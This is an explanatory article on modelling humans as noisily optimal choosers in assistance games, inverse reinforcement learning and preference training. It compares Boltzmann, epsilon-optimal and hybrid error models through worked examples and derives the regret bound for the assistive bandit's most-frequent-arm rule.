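# Noisily Optimal Human Policies: Modelling a Person Who Usually Picks the Best Action

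## Human choice with errors and the assistant's problem

A noisily optimal human policy is a model of a person who makes mistakes but picks the best action more often than any other. It doesn't otherwise specify the pattern of mistakes. Artificial intelligence researchers use it, alongside narrower models of human error, to design systems that infer what someone wants from their actions.

Suppose an AI assistant watches a person set up a desk on ten mornings. The person puts the monitor on the left seven times and on the right three times. When the assistant has to arrange the desk itself the next day, the obvious guess is left, which assumes that the three other choices were mistakes. But the person could have been trying the right side because they don't yet know which is more comfortable, and could have chosen the left out of habit. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell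 and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar desk example to explain the usual inference, in which a robot that sees one configuration more often concludes that the person likes it more.

### Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

The simplest formal version of the scene is a bandit, a repeated choice among options ("arms"), each of which pays rewards from its own fixed distribution. Each desk layout is an arm, and the reward is the comfort of a day's work, which varies around a fixed average. The best arm is the one with the highest average. Regret is the expected reward that a player loses, summed over rounds, by not always taking the best arm:

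regret after T rounds = Σ (μ* − μ of the arm taken in round t)

where μ is an arm's average reward and μ* that of the best arm. If the left layout is worth 5 a day on average and the right one 4, the ten mornings cost the person a regret of 3.

In a bandit, today's choice does not change what is on offer tomorrow. Most tasks are less forgiving, and for these researchers use a Markov decision process (MDP). Its parts are:

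- states, the situations a person can be in (the desk is cluttered, or it is clear);
- actions, the things a person can do there (tidy up, or start work at once);
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action (tidying turns a cluttered desk into a clear one, here with certainty);
- a reward for each step (tidying costs 1 in effort);
- a discount factor γ, at most 1, which shrinks later rewards (with γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 one step ahead counts as 4.5 now).

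A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for example "tidy a cluttered desk nine times in ten". To judge an action in an MDP one has to look past its immediate reward, and the quantity that does this is Q*(s, a), the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [reward now + γ × the highest Q* available in the next state].

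Suppose a clear desk is worth 5 to someone who uses it well. Tidying then has a Q* of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. If starting work on the cluttered desk gives a reward of 2 and ends the session, its Q* is 2. Tidying is therefore the optimal action, the one with the highest Q*, even though its immediate reward is lower. An assistant that looked only at immediate reward would record tidying as a mistake.

An MDP with a single state is a bandit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats MDPs and bandits as the "stateful" and "stateless" cases of one problem. With one state, ranking arms by Q* is the same as ranking them by average reward.

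### Where the assistance framing comes from

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the assistant's problem its usual form, a game between a human and a robot who both receive the human's reward. The human knows the reward function, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over possible ones and learns by watching the human. In earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour in an MDP), the robot passively observed someone acting optimally alone. In the shared game the human has a reason to teach, for example by showing the robot where the spare coffee is, even when saying nothing would be the quickest way to get a cup. Fern and colleagues (2014) had studied a similar problem, the hidden-goal MDP, which treats the human as part of the environment. *AssistanceZero* (2025)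 credits both lines of work with introducing what researchers now call assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms for a repeated version with an informed human and an uninformed assistant.

Chan and colleagues' bandit problem belongs to the same family. In each round the human suggests an arm, the assistant pulls that arm or another, and only the human sees the reward. The retrospective *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* describes it as probably the simplest assistance game in which the human is still learning about their own rewards, and cites the 2016 game as the inspiration for the bandit problem.

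The robot's best strategy in such a game depends on how it expects the human to behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms amount to a best response to some fixed human policy when the reward function is unknown. Noisy optimality is one assumption about that policy.

### Why observation alone does not reveal a preference

The record of the ten mornings could come from someone who prefers the monitor on the left and slips three times in ten. It could also come from someone who prefers the right but reaches for the left out of habit, someone who doesn't care which side it is on, or, less plausibly, someone who dislikes the left and tends to choose what they dislike. The assistant should act differently tomorrow for each of these people, but it can't tell them apart from the ten choices alone.

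Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a theorem. They describe a person by a pair: a reward function, and a "planner" that converts reward functions into policies and so contains all of the person's rationality and bias. For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, since one can always pick the planner that outputs the observed policy regardless of the reward. Among the pairs that fit any given behaviour are

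- a person who wants nothing and acts this way anyway;
- a person who gets a reward of 1 for exactly the actions they take, and maximises it;
- a person with the opposite reward, who minimises it.

The theorem concerns deterministic policies and assumes the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching more mornings at the desk would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They argue that the strange pairs are among the simplest by this measure, so an observer cannot discard them for being complicated. They also argue that any sensible account of a person has a counterpart of about equal complexity with the reward reversed. Drawing on an earlier result about corrupted reward signals, they show that an agent that does not know the reward can do badly, because whatever policy it follows, some reward function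 gives it at least half of the worst regret possible.

These arguments rule out inferring a person's preferences from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with an assumption about how people err. The paper itself concludes that an observer needs such an assumption. An assistant that assumes the person is noisily optimal can immediately reject the creature of habit and the contrarian as explanations. The choices at the desk cannot show whether that assumption is justified, because that depends on how people actually err.

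### Why the assumption cannot be perfect optimality

Early work on inverse reinforcement learning made the most convenient assumption, that the person never errs. Under this assumption, the assistant can't learn which desk layout is better once the person has chosen each at least once. A perfectly optimal person would never choose the right-hand layout if the left-hand one were better, so a single morning on the right rules out that the left is better. A single morning on the left likewise rules out the reverse. The only remaining hypothesis is that the two layouts are exactly equal in value, so the assistant concludes that the person is indifferent, even after ninety-nine lefts and one right.

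Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine whether an algorithm can still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies when it assumes the wrong link between rewards and the person's behaviour. They find that an algorithm that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any departure from that assumption.

### Noisy optimality defined

Noisy optimality keeps the ranking and drops the perfection. In a bandit, let f(i) be the probability that the human chooses arm i. The human is noisily optimal if

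f(best arm) > f(i) for every suboptimal arm i.

Chan and colleagues use this condition to analyse a human who knows the best arm. They also assume that the human's choices in different rounds are independent and follow the same probabilities. A person can be noisily optimal while choosing the best arm less than half the time. With three layouts, for example, someone who chooses the best one 40% of the time and the others 35% and 25% of the time meets the condition, whichever of the two inferior layouts gets the 35%.

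In an MDP the condition has to hold in every state. Skalse and Abate write it as

the actions a with the highest π(a | s) = the actions a with the highest Q*(s, a), in each state s

where π(a | s) is the probability that the human takes action a in state s. With the values worked out above, a person who tidies a cluttered desk 55% of the time and starts work 45% of the time meets the condition in that state. Swap the percentages and the person fails it, however well they behave at a clear desk. Skalse and Abate also require that every action have some positive probability, though they expect that most reasonable algorithms could do without this.

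The equation above requires actions that are tied for best to be equally probable, so a person who is indifferent between the two best layouts but uses one of them 70% of the time would violate it. A looser version requires only that every optimal action be more probable than every suboptimal one, and this person satisfies it. The two versions are equivalent when a single action is best.

Both conditions concern probabilities, but an assistant sees counts. If a noisily optimal person prefers the right-hand layout and chooses it 55% of the time, there is still about a 10% chance that they will put the monitor on the left on at least seven of ten mornings. Under this assumption, the record at the desk is decent evidence that the person prefers the left, but not proof.

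When there are only two options, noisy optimality means choosing the better one more than half the time. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of risk preferences, uses a slightly stricter version of this model. A person answers a series of questions, each a choice between two risky prospects. The probability that they pick the one that is better by their own standard may vary from question to question, but it never drops below a fixed level above one half. Noisy optimality alone would let that probability get arbitrarily close to one half.

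### Two specific models of error

The first special case is the epsilon-optimal human, who knows the best action, takes it with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks uniformly at random among all actions. With N actions and a single best one,

π(best action) = 1 − ε + ε/N, and π(any other action) = ε/N.

The first expression includes ε/N because a random pick is sometimes the best action. At a desk with two layouts, ε = 0.6 gives the split of 70% to 30%. Any ε below 1 makes the policy noisily optimal. In experiments with four arms, Chan and colleagues set ε to 0.1, which gives the best arm 92.5% of the choices.

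The second is the Boltzmann-rational human, whose probability of taking an action grows exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b))

The sum in the denominator, over all actions b, makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a bandit, the arm's average reward replaces Q*. The inverse temperature β sets how accurately the person chooses. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the optimal actions. The policy is noisily optimal for any β above zero.

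Even an assistant that is sure of this formula cannot infer from choices alone how much a person cares. If a person choosing between two layouts picks one 70% of the time in the long run, β times the difference in value is about 0.85. That result fits a careful person with a mild preference (β = 1 and a difference of 0.85) or a careless person with a strong one (β = 0.1 and a difference of 8.5). *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) states the general rule that choices identify only the product of the inverse temperature, β, and the scale of the rewards.

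*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) analyses how probable a single suboptimal choice is under the true reward function. The probability is at most exp(−β × the value lost). For a loss of 1, this is 0.37 when the assistant assumes β = 1 and about 0.00005 when it assumes β = 10. The more accurate the assistant believes the person to be, the more strongly one mistake counts as evidence against the true reward function. If the assistant assumes the person is perfectly optimal, one mistake rules out the true reward function entirely.

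### Loose uses of the terms

Terminology varies between papers, and the same term can refer to different models. For the Boltzmann formula, Ghosal and colleagues write "noisy-rational", Armstrong and Mindermann write "noisily rational", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write "noisily expert". Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use "noisily-optimal" loosely for models that add random error to optimal behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues use "noisily-optimal" in one place as a synonym for ε-optimal and in another for the whole class defined by the inequality above. "ε-optimal" also has another meaning. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), it describes a choice whose expected reward is within ε of the best, which doesn't directly specify how often the person picks the best option.

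People understandably equate noise with the Boltzmann formula, since the formula is so common. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), it is still the standard model of human choice in learning from human feedback, where developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of a model's outputs. But the formula assumes that people make worse errors less often. A guarantee proved for people who are "noisily rational" in the Boltzmann sense may depend on that assumption, so it may not hold for everyone who usually picks the best action.

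The formula has variants. Some authors use β for the temperature, the inverse of its meaning above, so a high value means careless choice. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to the total reward of a sequence of actions, which gives a different policy from applying it to Q* at each step. The difference matters because, as Skalse and Abate point out, policies of the related maximum causal entropy model, in which a person also values keeping their future choices random, can favour suboptimal actions and so fall outside the noisily optimal class.

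Below, "noisily optimal" has its wide sense, in which every optimal action is more probable than every suboptimal one, whatever the pattern of errors. "Boltzmann-rational" refers only to the formula with Q*, and a higher β always means more accurate choice.

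## Noisy optimality and Boltzmann rationality on one choice among three options

Suppose a person orders lunch every day from three dishes: a curry worth 10 to them, a soup worth 9 and a salad worth 0. They know these values, and each day's order is independent of the others. Ordering soup is a small mistake and ordering salad is a large one. Noisily optimal people can differ greatly in how they divide their mistakes between soup and salad.

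A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 orders the dishes with probabilities proportional to e^10, e^9 and e^0. That comes to 73.1% curry, 26.9% soup and 0.003% salad. They make a mistake on more than a quarter of days, but it is almost always the cheap one, so their average loss is

0.269 × 1 + 0.00003 × 10 ≈ 0.27 per lunch.

An epsilon-optimal human with ε = 0.1 orders curry 93.3% of the time and each of the other dishes 3.3% of the time. They make a quarter as many mistakes as the Boltzmann human, but half of these are salads, so their average loss is higher, at 0.033 × 1 + 0.033 × 10 ≈ 0.37. To lose as little as the Boltzmann human, they would have to make a mistake on fewer than 5% of days.

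A lopsided human might order curry 50% of the time, soup 1% and salad 49%. This person is also noisily optimal, because they order the best dish, curry, most often, yet they lose an average of 4.91 per lunch, almost half of what the curry is worth. Someone who orders soup 60% of the time and curry 40% loses only 0.6 on average, but is not noisily optimal because they order the second-best dish most often.

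| Human | Curry (10) | Soup (9) | Salad (0) | Average loss | Noisily optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% | 0.27 | yes |
| Epsilon-optimal, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.37 | yes |
| Lopsided | 50% | 1% | 49% | 4.91 | yes |
| Soup-lover | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.60 | no |

From noisy optimality, an assistant can therefore work out which option to pick for a person, but very little about how well the person does alone. For a person who follows the Boltzmann formula, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* gives an upper bound on the loss, which comes to ln N / β for a single choice among N options. With three dishes and β = 1, the bound is 1.10, whatever the dishes are worth. No such bound exists for noisily optimal people in general. If every dish were worth a hundred times as much, the lopsided human would lose 491 per lunch.

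### How the classes nest

A policy ranks the options if it always gives a more valuable option a higher probability. These ranking policies form a class between the two models. Every Boltzmann policy with a finite positive β is a ranking policy, since exp(βv) increases with the value v. Every ranking policy is noisily optimal, since it gives the best option the highest probability.

Neither step works in reverse. Someone who orders curry 60% of the time, soup 30% and salad 10% ranks all three dishes correctly but doesn't fit the Boltzmann formula. They order curry twice as often as soup, which implies a β of about 0.7. With that β, they would order soup about 500 times as often as salad, but they order it only three times as often. The lopsided human is noisily optimal but ranks salad above soup.

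The epsilon-optimal human falls just outside the ranking class. They never order a worse dish more often than a better one, but they make every error equally often, so they order the soup as often as the salad. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* includes the ranking condition among its axioms, calling it "policy monotonicity", and lists ε-greedy choice, the equivalent rule for artificial agents, among the rules that violate it. A person who never errs also violates it, because they order neither the soup nor the salad and the two still tie.

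The economists Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey included the same ranking condition in their definition of regular quantal response, a class of choice rules for players in games. These rules must also give every option some chance of being chosen, respond to changes in value without sudden jumps, and make an option more likely when its own value rises. The Boltzmann formula is the best-known rule of this kind.

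These comparisons all take the values as known. An assistant usually has to infer them, and then it can't tell from a single menu that a person departs from the Boltzmann formula. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some set of values. The lopsided human's orders fit the formula perfectly if the curry is worth 3.91, the salad 3.89 and the soup 0. To detect the departure, the assistant would need independent evidence of what the dishes are worth, or orders from different menus.

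### What the choices reveal

For a Boltzmann human, the logarithm of the odds between two options is proportional to the difference in their values:

ln(π(a) / π(b)) = β × (value of a − value of b)

In the lunch example, this gives 1 for curry against soup and 10 for curry against salad. So even an assistant that doesn't know β can conclude that the gap between curry and salad is ten times the gap between curry and soup.

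Whether the assistant needs this depends on its task. If all three dishes are available, it only has to know which is best, and noisy optimality is enough for that. If the curry sells out, it has to know which of the other two is better. The Boltzmann human's orders show this, as would those of anyone who ranks all the options. The assistant can't tell from noisy optimality alone whether the soup or the salad is better, and if it went by the lopsided human's second most frequent order, it would bring the salad.

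Suppose instead that the assistant can either get soup for certain or use an unreliable courier, who brings curry with probability p and salad otherwise. The courier is the better choice if 10p > 9, or p > 0.9. This threshold depends on the ratio of the gaps in value between the dishes, so a ranking isn't enough to find it. The assistant can calculate it with the Boltzmann formula, and β cancels out. But the formula can badly mislead the assistant if the human is epsilon-optimal. Such a human orders soup and salad equally often, so the assistant would infer that the two are worth the same. It would then accept any courier with some chance of bringing curry, and risk losing 9 to gain 1. It would still be right about which dish is best, and Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for Markov decision processes.

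Large gaps are hard to measure even for a true Boltzmann human. This person orders salad about once in 30,000 lunches. After a few hundred lunches, the assistant will almost certainly have seen no salads, so it can tell that the salad is a good deal worse than the soup but not whether it is 7 or 9 worse.

### Luce's axiom and the exponential form

The Boltzmann formula comes from R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom of 1959, a rule in mathematical psychology. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the derivation. Under Luce's axiom, each option has a positive desirability, and a person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total desirability. If desirability is the exponential of reward, the result is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

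The axiom implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. The Boltzmann human orders curry 2.7 times as often as soup, whether or not salad is on the menu. The epsilon-optimal human orders curry 28 times as often as soup when salad is on the menu, but 19 times as often (95% to 5%) when it isn't.

The exponential itself follows from a slightly stronger condition, that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values. Write ψ(d) for the odds when the difference is d. The odds of curry over salad equal the odds of curry over soup times the odds of soup over salad, so

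ψ(10) = ψ(1) × ψ(9)

and the same has to hold for any pair of differences. The only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β. The argument needs at least three options. With only two, any increasing curve meets the condition.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* uses this argument as the first step of a longer proof about how an artificial agent should choose, but Luce meant his axiom to describe people. An argument that a well-designed agent should satisfy the axiom isn't evidence that people do, so an assistant's designer can't use the proof to justify expecting Boltzmann errors from the user.

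### Random utility

Economists reached the same formula by assuming that people make no mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who maximises reward should nearly always have one best action in each situation, yet the choices researchers observe look random. Economists resolve this by assuming the person sees something the researcher doesn't. Each day the person adds a private "shock" to the value of each dish (they had curry last night, or it's cold outside) and orders the dish with the highest total.

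If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the choice probabilities exactly match the Boltzmann formula. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* cites a 1977 result by John Yellott that no other distribution of independent shocks gives this formula. With three or more options and independent, identically distributed shocks, independence of irrelevant alternatives holds only if the shocks are Gumbel. A person who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness follows the same rule, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, so choices alone can't show which account is correct.

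The person's orders are identical in the two cases, but an assistant that always brings curry helps in one and harms in the other. If the soup orders are mistakes, the person gains 0.27 per lunch from the assistant. If they reflect private shocks that average zero, the person gets ln(e^10 + e^9 + e^0) ≈ 10.31 per lunch by choosing freely and only 10 from constant curry, so the assistant leaves them 0.31 worse off.

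Other shock distributions break the exponential form but keep the ranking, as long as every dish's shocks follow the same distribution and can take any value. If some dishes vary more than others, even noisy optimality can fail. Suppose the curry is always worth 10, but each day one coin flip raises or lowers the soup's value by 20, and another raises or lowers the salad's by 100. The average values are still 10, 9 and 0. The person orders salad whenever its value goes up, which is half the time, and curry only when the soup and salad both go down, which is a quarter of the time. They therefore order the dish with the lowest average value most often, even though they pick the best dish of the day every day.

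Both readings of the formula also treat each day's deviation as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan object to this with the example of a commuter who has three routes worth 5, 4 and 1, and takes the route worth 4 four days in a row. With the rewards fixed and known, the Boltzmann model still gives a 72% probability that the commuter will take the best route on the fifth day. A habit, or a private reason that lasts all week, would make a fifth trip on the same route much more likely.

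### Maximum entropy and constant errors

A third argument for the formula, given in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, starts with a person who settles for a satisfactory average reward instead of the maximum. Many policies reach a given average. An observer who follows the principle of maximum entropy picks the most random of these, so as to add no further assumptions, and that policy is Boltzmann. At lunch, the most random policy that averages 9.73 has β = 1. A person who settles for a lower average has a lower β.

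*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) gives one reason someone would settle for less than the best option. Its decision-maker searches by drawing samples and keeping the best, and each extra sample improves the expected result by less than the one before. In the paper's example, where each sample subtracts 0.02 from the result, the best plan is to stop after about 35 samples.

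The result of the maximum entropy argument depends on what the observer holds fixed. If the observer knows how often the person picks the best option, rather than their average reward, the most random policy spreads the errors evenly over the remaining options. This is the epsilon-optimal policy. The same principle can therefore yield either model, so it can't settle whether worse errors are rarer.

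Constant errors make sense when a person misreads the menu, presses the wrong button or isn't paying attention, because they may then be as likely to end up with the salad as with the soup. Game theorists call such slips trembles, after Reinhard Selten's 1975 work on players whose hands may shake. Selten's players can be more prone to some slips than others, and the epsilon-optimal human is the special case in which all slips are equally likely. Constant-error models of experimental choice assume the same probability of a slip on every question in a series, however much is at stake.

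### Red buses, blue buses and duplicate dishes

The best-known objection to the Boltzmann formula concerns options that are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally, so the formula gives each a probability of one half. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. The formula now treats the commuter as having three equally good options, so the predicted probability of driving falls from a half to a third. But a commuter who doesn't care about colour would still drive half the time. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* traces the problem to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960 and gives a modern version, in which a language model has eleven equally good responses and ten are paraphrases of each other. The formula gives the ten paraphrases 91% of the probability in total and the one different response 9%.

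Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction on 77 people recruited online, who picked a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group chose between a left-hand and a right-hand path of equal length, and 47.5% went left. The other group had one left-hand path and three similar right-hand ones. The Boltzmann formula predicts that the share going left would fall to 23%, but it was 41%. This second group had only 37 people, which was enough to reject the Boltzmann figure but not to show that the extra paths made no difference.

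Duplicate options can break noisy optimality too. Suppose the restaurant lists the same curry under three names. The Boltzmann formula would raise curry's total share to 89%, but a person who realises that the three are the same dish might keep ordering curry 73.1% of the time and pick a name at random. Each name then gets 24.4%, while the soup still gets 26.9%. Soup is the most frequent order, although the person's tastes and rate of mistakes haven't changed. An assistant that counted orders by name would bring soup. This happens whenever the number of copies exceeds the odds of the best option over the runner-up, which are 2.7 here. The epsilon-optimal human orders curry 28 times as often as soup, so it would take 29 names to mislead the assistant.

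The grid experiment shows how this could happen. With two paths, slightly more people went right than left. With four, 41% took the single left-hand path, and an average of about 20% took each of the three right-hand paths.

The replies to the objection change what counts as one option:

- The nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1978, sorts similar options into groups. A person first chooses a group and then an option within it, with a separate β for each group. If the person sees the three curries as identical, the group competes with the soup as a single dish.
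- The attribute rule of Faruk Gul and colleagues, as Bobu and colleagues describe it, has the person first choose an attribute, such as "curry", and then an option that has it.
- Bobu and colleagues' own model handles options that shade into one another, such as paths across a room. It divides each path's weight, exp(reward), by how much the path resembles all the others, so a path in a crowd counts for less.

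The same repair works for noisy optimality. If the assistant counts orders by dish instead of by name, the curry is back at 73.1%. But the assistant then has to know which options the person regards as the same, and a count of choices doesn't include that information.

### The hybrid model for comparisons

When people compare just two options at a time, duplicates have less room to do harm. Comparisons of this kind are the usual data for training AI systems on human preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers with a mixture of the two error models. With probability 0.9 the person follows the Boltzmann formula, applied to the total reward of each clip, and with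 probability 0.1 they answer at random:

P(prefers clip 1) = 0.9 × exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) + 0.05

where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the clips. The 0.05 is half of the 10%, since a random answer favours each clip equally often.

Christiano and colleagues added the constant because they believed raters have a fixed chance of error that doesn't shrink to zero even when one clip is far better. A rater comparing the curry with the salad would pick the salad about once in 22,000 comparisons under the Boltzmann formula alone, and once in 20 with the constant.

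The difference affects what a system learns. Suppose the rater makes random slips at this rate and the system fits the Boltzmann formula without the constant. Because the salad wins 5% of the time, the system estimates the gap between curry and salad as ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 instead of 10. It estimates the gap between curry and soup as about 0.9, close to the true value of 1. The system gets the order right but estimates the large gap as only about three times the small one, so it would accept the unreliable courier at p = 0.7 when it should require 0.9.

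A human who follows the hybrid model at lunch orders curry 69.1% of the time, soup 27.5% and salad 3.3%. These frequencies rank all three dishes but don't fit the Boltzmann formula, so the human's policy belongs to the middle class.

There is little evidence for the figure of 10%. Christiano and colleagues list experiments that remove other parts of their method one at a time, but none that removes this constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they don't explain how they chose the constant, and estimates it from data instead. The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) builds both kinds of error into its simulated teachers, who follow a Boltzmann formula with an adjustable β and then reverse their answer with a fixed probability ε. A 5% chance of reversal is equivalent to a 10% chance of a random answer, since half of all random answers are right.

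### Label noise in recent preference training

For language models, raters compare two written answers to the same prompt. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to make preferred answers more likely, without a separate reward function. Standard DPO keeps the Boltzmann formula but drops Christiano and colleagues' constant error rate. Much of the research on noisy labels in 2025 and 2026 restores a constant error rate in some form.

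The simplest way to simulate noise is to reverse a fixed share of the labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does this and describes it as a standard protocol. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the damage by comparing a model trained with some labels reversed to one trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean no damage. Plain DPO's win rate is 45.9% when 10% of the labels are reversed and 34.5% when 30% are. Another AI model judged the comparisons.

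If the rate of reversal ε is known, a developer can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, in which L is the usual loss for a label and L′ the loss for the same label reversed:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

When the loss is averaged over correct and reversed labels, the L′ terms cancel, leaving the loss on the correct label. At ε = 0.5, the labels carry no information and the denominator is zero. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) uses the same name for a different method, label smoothing, whose loss has a plus sign, (1 − ε)L + εL′. Label smoothing makes the model less confident but doesn't cancel the errors.

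Another approach doesn't require ε. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses losses for which L + L′ is always the same constant, K. If a label is wrong with probability ε, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)L + ε(K − L) = (1 − 2ε)L + εK

For any ε below one half, whatever minimises L also minimises this. The rater therefore only has to be right more often than wrong, which is noisy optimality for two options. But the best score for a pair is the same at every ε below one half, so it doesn't depend on how lopsided the choices were. As in the lunch example, the system can't recover the size of a preference.

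A constant ε may also be the wrong description of the errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons. It argues that noise depends on the case, with more disagreement over complex or ambiguous prompts. On such prompts, many of the labels may not be errors, because neither answer is clearly better. *PLC-DPO* (2026) separates pairs whose label should be reversed from pairs that shouldn't count in either direction.

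The share of wrong labels is a poor guide to the harm they do, as the number of mistakes was in the lunch example. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulates raters who follow the Boltzmann formula, and 33.6% of their 300,000 labels differ from what a perfect rater would have given. The predicted relationship between performance and the amount of data still appears, though the fit is a little looser. Boltzmann errors fall mostly on pairs that are nearly tied, where a wrong label does little harm.

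Systematic errors can do more harm than random ones, even at a lower rate. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares reversing labels at random with reversing them based on answer length, which creates a bias towards shorter answers. When at least 20% of the labels were reversed by length, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. Four in five labels in such a dataset could still be right, but a rater with this bias would reliably choose the worse answer whenever it was the shorter one, so they wouldn't be noisily optimal on those pairs.

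## A bandit whose human player knows the best arm

The person who chooses between curry, soup and salad now has an AI assistant order for them. Each morning they name a dish, and the assistant orders either that dish or another. The person knows how much they liked the meal, but the assistant never finds out. It can learn only from the person's requests so far, some of which are mistakes.

Chan and colleagues call this an assistive multi-armed bandit. Each round t has three steps:

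1. The human suggests an arm.
2. The assistant pulls an arm, which may be a different one. It can take into account today's suggestion and all earlier suggestions and pulls.
3. The human sees which arm the assistant pulled and the reward. The assistant doesn't see the reward.

Regret depends only on the arms the assistant pulls, so a bad suggestion adds no regret if the assistant overrides it. The human knows the average rewards from the start, so they learn nothing from the third step, whereas in the general problem they may still be learning from the rewards which arm is best. In each round, they suggest arm i with a fixed probability f_i, independently of other rounds and of what the assistant does. They are noisily optimal, so f*, the probability that they suggest the best arm, is higher than f_i for every suboptimal arm.

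An assistant that always obeys repeats all of the human's mistakes. If the human suggests the best of three arms 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time, and each wrong arm is worth 1 less than the best, the pair loses an average of 0.6 per round, however long they play.

### The most-frequent-arm rule

Chan and colleagues' assistant instead pulls whichever arm the human has suggested most often so far, counting today's suggestion. The assistant doesn't need to know β or whether the human follows the Boltzmann formula. It also doesn't need to observe any rewards or have prior beliefs about them.

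Their first proposition is that the rule's expected regret after T rounds is at most

Σ Δ_i / (√f* − √f_i)²

where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms and Δ_i = μ* − μ_i is the gap between the best arm's average reward and arm i's. T doesn't appear in the bound, so the total regret stays finite however long the pair plays.

Chan and colleagues only sketch the proof. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) proves the main step in full for a different problem, in which a language model answers the same question many times and a vote picks the most common answer. The full argument has five steps.

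**Step 1** compares one suboptimal arm i with the best arm. Each round scores +1 if the human suggests arm i, −1 if they suggest the best arm, and 0 otherwise. S is the total after t rounds. The assistant can pull arm i in round t only if the human has suggested arm i at least as often as the best arm, which means S ≥ 0.

**Step 2: use an exponential.** For any λ ≥ 0, the quantity exp(λS) is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever S ≥ 0. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability that S ≥ 0. Since the rounds are independent, that expected value is a product of t identical factors:

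P(S ≥ 0) ≤ (1 − f* − f_i + f_i e^λ + f* e^−λ)^t

**Step 3: choose the best λ.** The bracket is smallest when e^λ = √(f*/f_i). This is a legitimate choice only if f* is at least f_i, and here the proof uses noisy optimality. The last two terms in the bracket then both equal √(f* f_i), so the bracket becomes

1 − f* − f_i + 2√(f* f_i) = 1 − (√f* − √f_i)²

**Step 4: simplify.** Since 1 − x is never more than e^−x,

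P(S ≥ 0) ≤ exp(−t(√f* − √f_i)²)

A limit obtained with an exponential in this way is called a Chernoff bound. The chance that arm i leads the count shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

**Step 5: add up the rounds.** Let c = (√f* − √f_i)². The expected number of times the assistant pulls arm i is at most e^−c + e^−2c + e^−3c + …, which is less than 1/c. Each of these pulls adds Δ_i to the regret, so summing Δ_i/c over the suboptimal arms gives the bound.

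### What the bound comes to

For the human who picks the three arms with frequencies 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with gaps of 1, each wrong arm contributes 1/(0.632 − 0.548)² ≈ 139, so the bound is about 279. For an epsilon-optimal human with frequencies 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033 and the same gaps, the bound is about 3.3.

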